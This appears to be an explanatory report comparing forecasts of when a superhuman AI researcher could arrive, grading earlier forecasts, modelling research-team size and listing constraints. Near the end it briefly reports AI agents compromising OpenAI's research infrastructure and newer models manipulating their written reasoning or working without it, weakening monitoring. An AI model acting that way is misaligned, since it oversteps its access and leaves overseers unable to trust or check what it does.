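*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses six methods to estimate when a "superhuman AI researcher" could arrive. A company has one when it would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. One method extrapolates from Anthropic's data and gives a date of late 2027. The other five give dates from February 2027 to mid-2028, but the methods are not independent, because several use the same evidence from Anthropic.

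### Forecasts of different events

Published forecasts look further apart than they are, because people use "AI timelines" for several different events.

| Forecaster | When | Event | Date or probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | October 2025, repeated September 2026 | AI researcher that works under human supervision | Target of March 2028, no probability |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | A company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Median of mid-2028 |
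| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 50% before 2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Zvi | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Under 50% in 2027 |
| *METR Time Horizons* | 2026 | Artificial general intelligence | Median of about three years |

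In the worked projection, the date depends heavily on how the capability is defined. On the four-month trend, agents would be able to do a week's work with 80% success in June 2027 and a year's work with 80% success in April 2029, so two people who agree on every measurement could still give dates 22 months apart. The doubling time matters about as much, since changing it from four months to seven delays the date for a year's work at 50% success by 21 months.

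Some forecasters do disagree about the same event. Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under", whereas Lifland and colleagues consider it likely. The difference between them is small, but OpenAI's target is harder to reconcile with either forecast, because its date is later even though a supervised researcher sounds easier to build than one that could replace everybody. However, The Information reported the target in autumn 2025, before most of the recent evidence appeared, and a company may set a date it is confident of meeting.

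In August, Kokotajlo gave a superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. By November, he and his colleagues all expected it in 2027, mainly because of METR's review of Anthropic. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. The difference between Kokotajlo's two forecasts is larger than the difference between his November forecast and Zvi's.

80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI* reports that METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up is uncertain and that the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3x to 3x. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to AI, so Lifland and colleagues use an AI contribution of 1.7x. If the true speed-up were 1.3x, the same calculation would give an AI contribution of only 1.24x, which would make a superhuman researcher in 2027 much less likely.

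Some of OpenAI's data are less dramatic. On its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, about 17% faster than the 14 points a year Epoch AI estimates for the period since late 2024. The two versions of the index may not be fully comparable.

The 2027 forecasts therefore depend heavily on whether Anthropic's recent pace is real, will continue, and applies to work that has no clear score. They come largely from people who already expected AI to change research very quickly.

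### How earlier forecasts fared

The best-documented test is AI 2027, a 2025 scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and others that described month by month how AI might automate coding and then research. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress was about 65% as fast as predicted, so a change predicted to take a year would have taken about 18 months. Most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

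At that pace, the scenario's transition from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of within 2027. By July 2026, new data had raised the estimate of the pace to about 75%. The forecasters graded their own work, though their predictions were specific enough for others to check.

By August 2025, readers of tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, had noticed that the AI 2027 scenario predicted faster progress than was occurring. GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, while one of the curves published with the scenario reached four hours at the end of 2025.

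In 2026, forecasters underestimated AI progress more often than they overestimated it. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had predicted that AI would speed up research by 1.15 to 1.3 times that year, according to Zvi. In August, the AI Futures Project's most aggressive forecast gave a less than 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November. Its forecasters now infer a speedup of that size from METR's report.

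Researchers had also predicted that the 50% horizon on tasks that models complete without writing out their reasoning would reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's is probably 15 to 40 minutes, so the prediction may have come true more than three years early. The estimate is rough because Astra completed most of the available tasks.

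OpenAI says it met its September 2026 target for a research intern, but it chose both the definition and the measurements.

Some forecasts have been too early and others too late, so no simple correction will fix the next one. Someone who had moved every date later after AI 2027's poor start would have been even more surprised by the progress in 2026.

### The delay before organisations change

An organisation may take years to reorganise around agents that are already good enough. Fourie (2026), in *AI and the Research Team*, looked for such changes in academic research by following 2,279 research leaders and counting the authors on each of their 36,186 preprints (papers posted before formal publication). If AI was changing team size, it should have affected people who mostly do theory or computing more than those who work in laboratories or in the field.

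Fourie detected no difference through December 2025, or in a provisional extension to June 2026. He doesn't conclude that AI has no effect. In a survey from February and March 2026, only 20% of quantitative social scientists used coding agents regularly, and the surge in use had begun in late December. Teams form well before their papers appear, so he expects no visible change before the second half of 2026.

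His model also suggests that automation could make teams larger for a long time. A laboratory has a leader and other members, and AI takes over a share s of the members' work at a tenth of the cost of a person. With Fourie's benchmark values, the number of members, compared with a team without AI, is

m = (1 − s)/(1 − 0.9s)^2.5

The numerator is the share of work that people still do, and the denominator reflects how much more work the laboratory takes on as work becomes cheaper. If AI does half of the work, each unit of work costs 55% of what it used to, so the laboratory takes on about 4.5 times as much. People do half of that, so the team grows to 2.2 times its original size.

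| Share of work AI does | Members compared with a team without AI |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.2x |
| 80% | 4.8x |
| 93% | 6.5x |
| 99% | 2.5x |
| 100% | 0 |

In this example, the team grows until AI does about 93% of the work and then shrinks very quickly. Few laboratories could pay for such growth, and the model holds wages and the price of AI constant. But a growing workforce doesn't show that agents are far from being able to replace it.

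Fourie uses METR's time horizons to estimate when the peak would come in fields where software could in principle do all of the members' work. If adoption were immediate, his median estimate would be early 2027. He then adds six months to two years for researchers to adopt agents and publish the results, which moves the median to mid-2028. If adoption levels off between 80% and 100% of the work, the peak has about a 50% chance of ever happening.

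AI companies adopt their own agents much earlier than most academics do, but dismissing staff is a bigger step than using a new tool. Adding Fourie's range to the July 2028 projection gives a date between early 2029 and mid-2030. Adding it to late 2030, the date that results on OpenAI's real tasks suggest, gives spring 2031 to late 2032. These dates still do not account for coordination and research judgement.

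Proving the capability would take even longer. If the hypothetical laboratory's agents became good enough in July 2028 and its director started her two-year test immediately, the test would end in July 2030.

### What could push the date back

Computing power is the most obvious constraint. Anthropic says that chip production, electricity or connections between processors could limit progress even if researchers keep finding better methods, though it considers a lasting stall unlikely. Lifland and Kokotajlo expect training computation and research staff to grow more slowly. Either change would lengthen the doubling time, and each month added to it would delay the capability by seven months across seven doublings.

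The training pauses of 2026 had a much smaller effect. In July, after its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a system it uses for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. New security restrictions on Astra followed in August, but OpenAI reports that in the following week other models made up for about 85% of the processor use that Astra lost. By late November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra, as Zvi describes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

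A pause of a few weeks on one model or method barely changes a projection that runs for years. A broad slowdown would change it much more. If companies halved the pace of progress from January 2027, so that each doubling took eight months, the July 2028 date would move to about the end of 2029.

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for a voluntary slowdown, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown in their forecast for 2027, but they published it partly to argue for one.

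Governments could also delay the replacement of staff without delaying the technology. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wants AI companies' voluntary safety frameworks to become mandatory, with outside auditors to enforce them. If a law required a qualified person to approve every large training run, a laboratory would still need people for those decisions even if its agents could make them.

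Pachocki expects that progress will increasingly be limited by how well companies can monitor their models. One of their main methods is to read the reasoning a model writes as it works, but newer models can manipulate that text or do complex tasks without it. Companies may therefore need more people for oversight as they need fewer for coding. At OpenAI, documented time spent on safety and alignment rose by 77% between January and September 2026, as the company hired people and existing researchers moved into the work.

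Suppose 40 of the invented laboratory's 500 staff worked on safety, and that work grew by 77%. The safety work would then need 71 people. If the director kept only 100 staff, 29 would be left to choose the projects, handle the faults that agents can't fix and do everything else. Agents could take over some of the safety work too, but the laboratory would still need a way to check those agents.
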